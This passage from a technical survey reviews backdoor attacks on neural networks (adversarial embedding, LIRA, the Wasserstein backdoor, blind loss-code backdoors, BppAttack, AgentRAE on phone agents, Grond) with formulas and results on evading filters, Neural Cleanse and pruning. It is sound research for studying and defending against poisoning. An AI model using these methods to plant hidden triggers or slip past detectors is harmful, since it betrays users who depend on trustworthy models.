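Because of the minus sign, the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator makes more mistakes. Whenever the discriminator detects a difference between the two groups, training shifts the classifier's weights to remove it, and the discriminator must then learn to detect another. Tan and Shokri set λ between 10 and 50, which weighted the penalty far more heavily than λ = 1 would.

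The attacker is aiming for a discriminator that can do no better than guess. In these experiments, the trigger was a white 4 × 4 square in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images. A discriminator that knows only this base rate should answer "5%" for every image, and its average loss is then

−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.150 + 0.049 = 0.199 nats

A discriminator that outputs 5% for every input has a loss of 0.199 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), and a perfect discriminator has a loss of 0. The classifier cannot hold the loss above 0.199 for long, because the discriminator can return to outputting 5%.

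A working backdoor has to stop short of this point. The final layer computes the label from the same latent vector, so the vector must contain enough information to determine whether the network will return the target label. Out of 100 images from ten equally common classes, 5 carry the trigger and about 9.5 of the clean ones belong to the target class. The discriminator can rule out a trigger in the other 85.5. For the 14.5 with the target label, the best probability it can assign to a trigger is 5/14.5, or about 34%, which gives an average loss of 0.093 nats over all 100 images. That is good enough for the attacker, since spectral signatures and activation clustering both examine one label at a time.

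### What the filters missed

Tan and Shokri applied both filters to the poisoned training set, trained a new network on the remaining images, and measured how often the trigger still worked. VGG is another standard network design.

| Network and dataset | Spectral signatures, ordinary attack | Spectral signatures, adversarial embedding | Activation clustering, ordinary attack | Activation clustering, adversarial embedding |
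|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

With VGG on CIFAR-10, the spectral signatures filter left 54 of the 2,241 poisoned images after the ordinary attack and 1,050 after adversarial embedding. The filter deletes about 46% of the images with the target label, so random deletion would have left about 1,200. On traffic signs, the filter did worse than random deletion, leaving 54% to 69% of the poisoned images instead of 31%. This means the poisoned images had come to look more typical of the target class than its genuine members.

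For activation clustering, Tan and Shokri also measured cluster quality with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one. With VGG, it fell from 0.998 to 0.0006 on CIFAR-10 but only to 0.642 on traffic signs. Even there, the backdoor still worked 74.3% of the time, although they had let the defender delete the cluster with more poison. A filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned images, because a small number of missed ones can plant the backdoor again, as Qi and colleagues' attacks showed.

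Adversarial embedding also made the backdoor harder to prune without losing accuracy. With VGG on CIFAR-10, pruning could still remove the backdoor completely, but by then accuracy had fallen to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. The attacker needed 1,000 passes through the data to achieve this, compared with 30 to defeat the filters.

Both filters need the poisoned training set, which a dishonest trainer would not share, so the pruning result matters more to a real victim than the figures in the table. Adversarial embedding also hides the poisoned images only inside the attacker's own network. A user who somehow had the set could therefore train their own network on it, as in the original version of spectral signatures, and filter the images using that network's latent representations. The ordinary attack in the table is in effect this case, since its network was trained on the same images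 without the penalty, and there the filter removed over 97% of the poisoned images.

### LIRA: learning the trigger and the classifier together

The trigger in those experiments was still a white square that anyone could see. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, worked on the trigger instead. Like the input-aware attack, LIRA uses a generator g that makes a different trigger for each image, but here the trigger is faint noise over the whole picture:

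T(x) = x + g(x), where no pixel changes by more than ε.

They set ε to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is just over one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Doan and colleagues formulate the attack as two nested problems. The outer one is to find the classifier f that minimises

Σ α · ℓ(f(x), y) + β · ℓ(f(T*(x)), c(y)),

where α and β are both 0.5. The inner one defines T*, which is the trigger function that minimises Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), c(y)) for that particular classifier within the limit ε. Every change to f therefore changes the best trigger, and every new trigger changes what f has to learn.

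Solving the inner problem again after each step would take far too long, so the method alternated between updating the generator and updating the classifier. Training tended to stall when both networks changed at every step, so the method kept the triggers fixed for a whole pass through the data before replacing them. Clean accuracy still lagged behind that of a model trained without a backdoor on every dataset except MNIST. Stopping the generator's training after 50 passes and continuing with the classifier alone solved this.

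LIRA reached an attack success rate of 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and its clean accuracy was at least as high as WaNet's. In a repeat of WaNet's human test, 40 people misjudged 50.4% of the images, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 28.0% for WaNet. LIRA also passed STRIP, probably for the same reason as the input-aware attack. It passed Neural Cleanse too, although the paper reverses that test's threshold, treating scores below 2 as the sign of a backdoor.

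### The Wasserstein backdoor

Nothing in LIRA's objective concerns the latent representation. Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, added the missing term and named the result the Wasserstein backdoor. The inner problem becomes

minimise Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), c(y)) + R(clean vectors, triggered vectors),

where R measures how far apart the two sets of latent vectors are. Tan and Shokri penalised the classifier, whereas here the penalty falls on the trigger generator, which has to find noise that moves an image in among the clean members of its new class.

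R is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into another. This is easy to compute for plain numbers: sort both sets and pair them off in order. If the clean values are 1, 2 and 3 and the triggered values are 4, 5 and 6, every pair is 3 apart and the distance is 3. For vectors with hundreds of entries, finding the best pairing is expensive. The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids this by projecting all the vectors onto a line, computing the simple distance there, and repeating the process for L different lines:

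R = √( (1/L) · Σ W² )

where W is the distance along one line. Unlike the gap between two means, it also registers differences in spread and shape.

Most random lines reveal little, so the usual method needs 1,000 to 10,000 of them. Doan and colleagues instead use one line per class, taken from the weights that the final layer uses to score that class, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten. The result can be zero even when the two distributions differ, so it is not a true distance in general, although they present a proof that it is. Their latent vectors have 512 entries, and two vectors that differ only at right angles to all ten lines have the same ten projections. R does not measure this difference, but a defender can still look for it.

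The term nevertheless had a large effect. Doan and colleagues measured the distance between clean and triggered vectors that received the same label and compared it with the distance between two random samples of clean vectors.

| Dataset and type of attack | Clean against clean | WaNet | LIRA | Wasserstein backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all-to-one | 0.010 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.045 |
| MNIST, all-to-all | 0.006 | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.021 |
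| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.261 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 0.027 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.125 |

LIRA's noise is harder to see than WaNet's warp but left about as large a trace inside the network. In the all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein term removed about two thirds of LIRA's distance, but the remaining distance was still three times that between two clean samples.

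On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein backdoor had a clean accuracy of 94% and an attack success rate of 99%, so the extra term reduced performance by about one point compared with LIRA. The noise limit was 0.01, twice LIRA's. The adjusted Rand index was at most 0.101 in all four combinations of network and dataset that Tan and Shokri had used, where adversarial embedding had reached 0.642. The attack also evaded spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning in Doan and colleagues' own tests.

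### An independent test

In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the Wasserstein backdoor under less favourable conditions, using triggers that had to work on one source class only and varying the number of poisoned images. With 500 poisoned images, the Wasserstein backdoor succeeded on 83.38% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.97% for BadNets. With 25, it succeeded on 7.69% and BadNets on 38.85%. They concluded that hiding the latent difference between clean and triggered images can make a trigger harder to learn. A dishonest trainer can compensate by using more triggered images.

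They then tested whether six detectors could tell 200 backdoored models from 200 clean ones, where guessing would score 50%. The results on CIFAR-10 depended on what the detector examined.

| Detector | What it examines | BadNets | Wasserstein backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | latent representations | 98.00% | 59.75% |
| SCAn | latent representations | 100% | 70.25% |
| ABS | single neurons that can change the label | 100% | 59.75% |
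| TND | the model's response to small input changes | 100% | 67.00% |
| K-ARM | triggers found by an improved Neural Cleanse search | 100% | 79.50% |
| MNTD | outputs on specially chosen inputs | 100% | 86.00% |

Activation clustering did little better than guessing, as Doan and colleagues had intended. But MNTD, which looks for inputs on which backdoored and clean models give the most different outputs, was right 86% of the time. The Wasserstein term does nothing to make the backdoored model's outputs resemble a clean model's.

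Tang and colleagues' attack, TSA, trains an honest model for comparison and learns a trigger that moves images close to one of that model's class boundaries. The backdoored model then learns to return the target label with limited confidence on images with the trigger, while a regularisation term penalises its largest departure from the honest model on inputs without the trigger. MNTD detected TSA with 51.25% accuracy, and K-ARM with 59.25%. TSA was also easier to learn than the Wasserstein backdoor, with an attack success rate of 79.07% from 25 poisoned images.

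### Blind backdoors: supplying only the loss code

All these attackers watch the training and can adjust λ if something goes wrong. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, consider an attacker who can do neither. The user trains the model on their own computers with their own trusted data, but uses open-source software in which the attacker has altered the code that computes the loss. The attacker knows the task and roughly what the data look like, but never sees the training examples, the settings, the running code or the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular software libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

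The malicious code computes the ordinary loss for each batch, then copies some of the images, adds the trigger, changes their labels and computes a loss on the copies. The triggered images exist only in memory while this happens, so anyone who searches the dataset will find nothing. The code returns a weighted sum to the training program:

ℓ_blind = α₀ · ℓ_main + α₁ · ℓ_backdoor + α₂ · ℓ_evasion

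The last term is optional and serves to defeat a particular defence.

The right weights depend on the data and the network, which the attacker does not know. The code therefore works them out during training with the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm. It computes the gradient of each loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and chooses the weights that minimise

‖ α₀∇ℓ_main + α₁∇ℓ_backdoor + α₂∇ℓ_evasion ‖²

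where no weight is negative and all of them add up to 1. Suppose there are two losses whose gradients are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1. The minimum is at weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and a small training step then lowers both losses equally fast. With equal weights, the loss with the longer gradient would fall nine times as fast as the other.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared automatic and fixed loss weights on a model that reads two-digit numbers. One backdoor trigger made the model return the sum of the digits and another their product, so 73 became 10 or 21. With automatic weights, the model read 96.04% of ordinary numbers correctly, added correctly 95.17% of the time and multiplied correctly 95.47% of the time. Fixed equal weights gave 94.48%, 93.13% and 94.03%.

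They also planted backdoors in models for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A nine-pixel pattern made the model return "hen" for 99% of triggered images and left clean accuracy unchanged at 69.1%. A single pixel worked equally often but lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points, and a toy placed in the scene lowered it by 0.4.

Some of the blind backdoors did more than return one wrong label. A model that counted the faces in a photograph could also identify four particular people, with 62% accuracy, when one pixel was turned off. Another model, which judged whether film reviews were positive, classified reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive in 98% of cases, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%. The attacker doesn't have to alter the input to this second model, because reviewers write the name themselves.

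### The evasion terms and the proposed defence

To defeat Neural Cleanse, the malicious code runs the Neural Cleanse search during training. When the search finds a patch that sends images to the target label, the code adds that patch to clean images and trains the model to classify them correctly. WaNet's noise mode works on the same principle, except that the attacker makes the near-triggers in advance instead of finding them with the defender's method. Neural Cleanse then found a larger mask in the backdoored ImageNet model than in a clean one. Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

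Another term targets SentiNet, a defence that maps which regions of an image most influence the predicted label. The term penalises the model if the map for a triggered image highlights regions that the map for the clean version does not. Adding it hid the trigger from SentiNet and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

The blind attack needed no special loss term to evade gradient shaping, which limits the influence of any unusual training example and adds random noise. This defence stopped an attack that poisoned 1% of the data, but the blind attack adds its loss to every batch, so backdoored examples are not unusual. Clean accuracy stayed at 66%, the same as for a model without a backdoor under this defence. With all three defences, the attack success rate remained above 99%.

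Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov state that a blind attack can evade any known defence, but they tested only one defence from each of three families. For methods that examine latent representations, they cite Tan and Shokri's result and argue that a similar loss term would work.

"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" proposes checking the training computation as a defense. Training software records the operations that produced the loss in a computational graph, which it needs to calculate the gradients. Each extra loss term requires another pass through the network, which adds a branch to the graph. An expert could publish a signed copy of the correct graph, and the user's software would compare it with the actual one at every training step. Every step needs checking because the attack still works if the code interferes with only some of the batches.

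This defence assumes that the signed graph is genuine and that the attacker controls only the loss code. It does not help a user who hands the whole job to a dishonest trainer, because the trainer would run the check.

### What the terms assume, and what they cost

The loss terms differ in how much the attacker must know about the defender. To shrink the activations that a pruning procedure targets, or to evade Neural Cleanse, the attacker runs the defender's algorithm during training, so the attack may not work against a different algorithm. Adversarial embedding and the Wasserstein backdoor are more general because they work against many statistics at once, but in both the attacker assumes that the defender will look at a particular layer.

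That may be a poor assumption. *FLARE* (2024) found that, in networks with an all-to-all BadNets backdoor, triggered images stood apart in the shallow and middle layers but much less in the deeper ones. Something similar could easily happen when a loss term makes the last hidden layer look clean, because the network still has to turn a triggered picture of a cat into something resembling a dog in some earlier layer, and a defender could look there.

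Later attacks kept the same approach. *DEFEAT* (2022) combines a faint, learned trigger with a constraint on latent representations, and *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong et al., 2022) forces the features of triggered images to mix with those of clean ones. BadEncoder applies loss terms to encoders, where the feature vector is itself the output. Grond constrains the weights, which none of the loss terms described here protect. Some defenses still assume that backdoor features and ordinary ones are separable in the latent representation, including *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which tests the assumption against attacks modelled on Adap-Blend.

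Clean accuracy drops only slightly where researchers have measured it, by under one point for the blind attack's evasion terms and by almost nothing for the Wasserstein backdoor. The attack success rate tends to fall more. Doan and colleagues cite 90% for adversarial embedding on CIFAR-10 and 94% on traffic signs, compared with 99% on both for their own attack. A likely reason is that a hidden backdoor has to move a triggered image in among the genuine members of the class, while an ordinary one only has to push it across the class boundary. Fainter triggers and fewer examples make this harder to learn.

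## BppAttack: contrastive learning and adversarial examples for a faint trigger

A trigger that people cannot see is often hard for a network to learn as well. LIRA addresses this by training a second network to find faint noise that the classifier responds to. In BppAttack (2022), Zhenting Wang, Juan Zhai and Shiqing Ma instead used a fixed image-processing operation as the trigger, which needs no second network, and changed how the classifier is trained so that it would learn the trigger.

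### A picture with fewer colours

An ordinary image file stores a pixel's red, green and blue values in 8 bits each, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. BppAttack cuts this colour depth to 5 bits, which leaves 32 evenly spaced values per colour. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, give a general formula for this rounding, or quantisation. For 5 bits it becomes

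T(x) = round(x / 255 × 31) / 31 × 255

Take a value of 100. Dividing by 255 and multiplying by 31 gives 12.16, which rounds to 12, and 12 / 31 × 255 is about 98.7. The pixel has become darker by 1.3 levels. The permitted values are 8.2 levels apart, so rounding never changes a value by more than half of that, or about 4 levels out of 255. The same calculation for other colour depths gives:

| Bits per colour | Permitted values | Distance between them | Largest change |
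|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 36.4 | 18.2 |

Rounding alone can leave visible marks. A sky that brightens smoothly from 100 to 140 turns into six flat bands, and people notice the edges between them. BppAttack hides the bands with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds one pixel at a time and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it has not reached yet. The next pixel in the row gets 7/16 of the error, and three pixels in the row below share the rest. In a uniform area with a value of 100, about 84% of the pixels end up at 98.7 and 16% at 106.9. The average is still 100, and people see a fine grain instead of bands.

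Dithering makes the picture look better but changes some pixels more than rounding alone could. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a step, or about 4 levels, but a pixel that goes from 100 to 106.9 has moved by almost 7. In the worst case, a pixel receives half a step of error from its neighbours and moves another half step when it is rounded, so the limit doubles to about 8 levels.

### Why ordinary training may miss the trigger

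The BadNets trigger puts the same bright pixels in the same place every time. BppAttack's rounding raises some pixel values and lowers others, depending on the image, so there is no fixed pattern to find.

A rough calculation shows how much the direction of the changes matters. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose a neuron adds them with weights of +1 or −1. Someone who knows the weights can change every number by 4 levels in the most effective direction and shift the sum by 4 × 3,072 = 12,288. Rounding errors have a typical size of 2.4 levels and no preferred direction, so they mostly cancel out and shift the sum by only about 2.4 × √3,072 ≈ 130. To detect the rounding, the network therefore has to learn something less direct, for example that values between the 32 permitted ones never occur.

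Ordinary cross-entropy training does little to guide the network towards such a feature. If the target label is "aeroplane", the training set contains some pictures that look like cats but are labelled "aeroplane". The network may treat these labels as random errors, as happened with WaNet when the warp was too weak. It may also learn a rule that is too broad, such as "slightly grainy pictures are aeroplanes", in which case other kinds of faint noise would activate the backdoor too. Wang, Zhai and Ma wanted the network to learn the trigger reliably and precisely.

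### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning compares images with one another, whereas cross-entropy compares the network's prediction for each image with that image's label. For each image, called the anchor, the trainer chooses positives and negatives. Training then moves the latent representations of the positives closer to the anchor's and those of the negatives further from it. When labels are available, the positives are usually the other images in the batch with the same label, and the rest of the batch are negatives.

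Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write out the loss for this supervised version in *AgentRAE*. They first scale every latent vector to length 1. Multiplying two such vectors r_i and r_j gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Dividing by a constant τ, the temperature, gives the similarity

s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / τ

The loss for anchor i is then

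L_i = −(1 / |P(i)|) · Σ log [ exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ik) ]

where P(i) is the set of positives, the outer sum runs over each positive j, and the inner sum runs over every other image k in the batch. The fraction in square brackets is close to 1 when the positive is much more similar to the anchor than anything else is. The full loss is the average over all anchors.

Suppose a batch contains an anchor, one positive with a cosine of 0.8 and one negative with a cosine of 0.6. With τ = 1, the fraction is 2.23 / (2.23 + 1.82) = 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. With τ = 0.1, the fraction is 2,981 / (2,981 + 403) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If training then lowers the negative's cosine to 0, the loss drops to about 0.0003.

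A low temperature makes the choice of negatives important. With τ = 0.1, a negative with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the anchor contributes 1,808 to the denominator, while one with a cosine similarity of 0 contributes 1. The network therefore learns mostly from negatives that it still represents as similar to the anchor, and an attacker who runs the training can choose which negatives to use. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) lists constructing positive pairs and sampling negatives among the points where an adversary can interfere with contrastive learning. In BppAttack, the attacker instead uses contrastive learning to plant a backdoor in an ordinary classifier.

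### Adversarial examples as negatives

An adversarial example is an image with a small change that someone has calculated to make a particular network give the wrong answer. Even a network without a backdoor is usually vulnerable. In the simplest method, the attacker computes how the loss towards a wrong label t depends on each pixel value, and then moves every value by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers this loss:

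x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), t))

Most attackers repeat this in several smaller steps. The perturbation that shifted the neuron's sum by 12,288 was of this kind, because it moved every number in the most effective direction.

Wang, Zhai and Ma use adversarial examples as negatives. They compute a small change to a picture of a cat that pushes the network towards "aeroplane", then train the network to separate the result from quantised images. The network should classify a quantised cat as an aeroplane but still recognise the adversarially altered cat as a cat. The two pictures have the same content and may differ from the original by similar amounts, so to tell them apart the network has to respond to the quantisation itself rather than to small perturbations in general.

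WaNet's noise mode has the same purpose, but its near-triggers are random. Adversarial examples depend on the network's current weights, so they exploit whatever shortcut the network is using at that point in training. The evasion term that blind backdoors use against Neural Cleanse works similarly, but it searches for patches. Adversarial examples take more computation than random noise because each step in generating them requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

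The adversarial examples also don't ensure that only 5-bit images activate the backdoor. An adversarial change hardly ever puts all the pixel values on a coarse grid, so a network could reject every adversarial example and still react to 4-bit or 6-bit images as well as 5-bit ones. To rule this out, the attacker would have to include images with the wrong colour depth and their correct label, which would be the closest equivalent of the noise mode. No choice of negatives could prevent accidental activation, because some old image formats store 5 bits per colour and a picture saved in one of them might activate the backdoor.

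### What the attack achieved

Wang, Zhai and Ma reported high attack success rates on the four datasets that Nguyen and Tran had used for WaNet: MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and CelebA. BppAttack also evaded the defences they tested. In their inspection study, people misjudged nearly half of the images, about as many as with LIRA.

The colour depth determines how strong the trigger is. Wu and colleagues varied it from 7 bits to 3 in BackdoorBench and found that fewer bits led to higher attack success rates. Fewer bits also make the trigger easier to see, because rounding to 3 bits can change a value by 18 levels.

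An attack's success also depends on the network's architecture. Wu and colleagues tried five attacks on three architectures. BppAttack, WaNet and SSBA, whose triggers change each image differently, generally did worse on VGG19-BN than on the other two. To find out why, they gave each network equal numbers of clean and triggered images and selected the images that activated each neuron most. They scored each layer by the highest share of triggered images in any one neuron's selection. Networks with high scores across their layers also had high attack success rates, and the scores for VGG19-BN were erratic and sometimes very low.

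VGG19-BN is the only one of the three without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Wu and colleagues suggest that these connections may amplify the backdoor's signal. This seems plausible for BppAttack, because a faint trace in the pixels could then reach the deeper layers without passing through every layer in between.

Raising the poisoning rate usually makes a backdoor stronger, but Wu and colleagues found that it can also make the backdoor easier to remove. Without a defence, attack success in their benchmark mostly rose with the poisoning rate. When a defender trained the finished network further on clean images, attack success rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell sharply. In LC, an attack they examined closely, the backdoored network classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. Further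 training on these images therefore probably changed the 10% network more, which disrupted its backdoor. An attacker who uses more triggered images to compensate for a faint trigger could also make the backdoor easier to remove.

Image compression is another weakness. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which is what many invisible triggers are made of. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) lists BppAttack among the affected attacks. The paper mainly considers poisoned datasets that are compressed before training, a step a dishonest trainer can skip. But it also reports that attack success dropped significantly when high frequencies were removed from triggered test images, so even a perfectly trained backdoor depends on the trigger reaching the model intact. Some attacks do survive compression, and the paper notes that they typically require control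 of the training process.

### Whether a faint trigger needs a special learning algorithm

In the main text, Wang, Zhai and Ma compare Neural Cleanse scores with and without contrastive adversarial training, but they do not compare attack success rates. Their comparison can therefore show that the training hides the backdoor, but it cannot support the other argument for the training, that the network needs it to learn a faint trigger.

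Training on adversarial examples would also explain the Neural Cleanse result, because it makes the network resist small pushes towards the target label. The defender's search then needs a larger change to reach that label, so the label no longer stands out. This would happen even if the training had not made the quantisation easier to learn.

Wu, Sun and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison. They applied several quantisation triggers to 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. In most of these attacks, they altered only images that already belonged to the target class and kept the correct labels. This makes the backdoor harder to learn, because the network can classify those images by their content and ignore the trigger.

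| Trigger | Labels | Training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits in all colours | correct | ordinary | 8.2% | 94.8% |
| 5 bits in all colours | changed to the target | BppAttack's | 12.5% | 94.5% |
| about 8 values for blue only | correct | ordinary | 68.6% | 94.8% |
| about 24, 48 and 8 values for red, green and blue | correct | ordinary | 76.6% | 94.7% |
| about 8 values for red only | correct | ordinary | 84.1% | 94.7% |

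The first two rows use the same faint trigger. BppAttack had both its own training method and the easier labels, yet it gained only 4.3 points. Because both changed at once, the table does not show how much the training method contributed, but together they did not make the trigger reliable at this poisoning rate. This does not contradict the high success rates that Wang, Zhai and Ma reported, since an attacker who runs the training can include far more triggered images.

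The other rows show that a network can learn quantisation through ordinary training if the trigger is strong enough. Reducing one colour to about 8 values can change it by 16 levels, four times as much as the original trigger. Wu, Sun and colleagues put much of this change into blue because people are less sensitive to blue. They rate the red version as too visible, although it had the highest success rate.

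They also found that the attack's success depends heavily on which images carry the trigger. While training a clean model, the attacker counts how often it classifies each image correctly and later gets it wrong. Images with many such reversals are hard to learn from their content, so a network trained on them is more likely to rely on the trigger. Wu, Sun and colleagues refined the method by also considering which wrong classes the model chose. At a poisoning rate of 1%, their blue trigger succeeded on 1.37% of images when they picked the training images to poison at random, and on 82.54% with their best selection method. For the trigger that used all three colours, the success rate rose from 1.16% to 83.88%. A data poisoner could do all of this without changing the victim's loss or training procedure.

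These results weaken the general claim that a faint trigger needs a special learning algorithm. They do not show whether the 5-bit trigger needs one, because it is much fainter than the versions that succeeded. A fair test would be to train the same network on the same quantised images with the same changed labels, once with ordinary cross-entropy, once with random near-triggers and once with adversarial negatives, and compare attack success at several poisoning rates.

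Existing software may not provide that test either. The released code, RU-System-Software-and-Security's *BppAttack* (2022), is a modified version of WaNet's. The documentation for a later reimplementation, BackdoorBench's *attack.Bpp*, describes its training as contrastive and adversarial. It lists a setting for the share of negatives, much like WaNet's noise rate, but none for the size or number of adversarial steps. BackdoorBench's results for BppAttack are therefore weak evidence about adversarial negatives, since simpler near-triggers could fill the same role.

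### A contrastive loss for small triggers

AgentRAE uses a contrastive loss more directly, to attack an agent that operates a mobile phone. The agent's model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns an action such as typing text or going to the home screen. The triggers are app icons in notifications, and each icon should produce a different action. The icons are visible, but they occupy only a small part of the screen. All the notifications also share the same frame, which dominates the latent representation, so different triggers have similar representations.

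Luo and colleagues split training into two phases. The first uses only screenshots with a trigger and applies the supervised contrastive loss. Screenshots with the same icon are positives, and those with different icons are negatives, even if the rest of the screen is identical. The second phase uses ordinary cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and triggered screenshots to teach the model which action belongs to which icon. It also includes notifications with harmless icons, paired with the correct action, so that the model does not react to the notification frame alone. These examples serve the same purpose as WaNet's noise mode.

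They compared this with plain BadNets-style poisoning, using three triggers on four agents. The action score in the table is the share of steps in ordinary use on which the agent chose the right action.

| Agent | Attack success, plain poisoning | Attack success, AgentRAE | Action score, plain poisoning | Action score, AgentRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick-aitw | 72.09% | 95.59% | 61.87% | 59.54% |
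| OdysseyAgent-app | 82.42% | 95.87% | 57.00% | 56.61% |
| OdysseyAgent-task | 36.55% | 91.93% | 56.05% | 56.00% |
| OdysseyAgent-random | 76.29% | 90.19% | 74.82% | 71.25% |

AgentRAE was more successful on every agent, and for eleven of the twelve combinations of agent and trigger. In the twelfth, the success rate fell from 77.29% to 76.52%. Ordinary performance also dropped by up to 3.6 points compared with plain poisoning. The higher success rates cannot be attributed entirely to the contrastive phase, because AgentRAE's training data also differed from the baseline's.

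The contrastive phase also does the opposite of the Wasserstein backdoor, since it gathers the screenshots for each trigger into a separate cluster. This should make the triggers easier to learn, but it could also help a defender who examines the latent representation to detect the backdoor. Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that AgentRAE evaded eight defences, including Fine-Pruning. They argue that defences that test every label in a fixed list do not suit an agent, because it produces an open-ended sequence of actions.

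## Grond: spreading the backdoor across the weights, and a retest of earlier attacks

A dishonest trainer can keep the training data and the loss secret but has to hand over the weights. The user can search them for neurons that seem to be part of a backdoor, or change them by training the network further. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xiaoyun Xu, Zhuoran Liu and colleagues tested earlier attacks against such defenses and found that most, including WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack, survived poorly. They then designed Grond, an attack that also hides the backdoor in the weights.

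### Twelve attacks and seventeen defences

Xu and colleagues collected 12 attacks and 17 defences. Nine of the defences try to remove a backdoor from a finished network, five try to detect one in a network, two look for triggers in incoming images, and one looks for poisoned examples in the training set. Only the nine removal methods have published results for all 12 attacks. The results for the other eight defences mostly concern Grond.

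Four of the nine prune the network, deleting neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor. A neuron here is a channel of a convolutional layer, and its output is a grid of values. Fine-Pruning is the oldest of the four. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) adds the most damaging noise it can find to the neurons' weights. This tends to activate a backdoor even without a trigger, and ANP uses the result to choose which neurons to delete. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) makes the network unlearn clean images and then restores its accuracy on them. Backdoor neurons stay inactive during the recovery, so RNP can identify them. Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) needs no images. It calculates from the weights how strongly each channel could amplify a change in its input, and deletes channels with unusually high values.

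The other five retrain the network. Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on clean images. FT-SAM does the same with an optimiser that also shrinks unusually large weights, on which backdoors tend to depend. I-BAU alternates between finding a change to the images that misleads the network and training the network to resist it. FST pushes the network away from its original features. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The researchers supplied clean images equal to 5% of the training set for Fine-Pruning and BTI-DBF, none for CLP, and 1% for the others, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10.

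The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. The attacks that poison training images used a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Attack | No defence | Average after pruning | Average after fine-tuning | After FT-SAM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.90% | 29.81% | 2.84% |
| Blend | 100% | 39.71% | 62.04% | 1.73% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 2.59% | 1.55% | 1.03% |
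| Input-aware | 97.10% | 0.77% | 4.46% | 2.87% |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 44.56% | 57.38% | 1.23% |
| BppAttack | 99.93% | 7.39% | 8.08% | 1.00% |
| LC | 100% | 37.99% | 22.60% | 1.91% |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 84.53% | 64.19% | 23.98% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67% | 66.10% | 33.34% | 22.40% |
| SSDT | 90.30% | 1.47% | 1.20% | 0.60% |
| DFST | 100% | 28.44% | 9.24% | 0.00% |
| DFBA | 100% | 5.01% | 54.59% | 5.24% |

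FT-SAM cut every attack's success rate below 24%. WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack were easier to remove than BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the table. Plain fine-tuning cut those three attacks to between 0.99% and 3.40%, but left BadNets at 43.96% and Blend, which mixes a noise pattern into the whole image, at 99.61%. So controlling the training did not make these three backdoors durable. Narcissus, which held up best, only poisons images that already belong to the target class.

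WaNet and the input-aware attack both withstood Fine-Pruning in Nguyen and Tran's tests, but in the retest Fine-Pruning cut their success rates to 4.60% and 1.22%. A likely reason is that Nguyen and Tran measured only the effect of deleting neurons, while the retest also included the method's second step, further training.

Results varied much more between defences than the averages show. DFBA inserts its backdoor by editing one neuron in almost every layer of a trained network. Every pruning method cut its attack success rate below 10%, but I-BAU and BTI-DBF left it at 100%.

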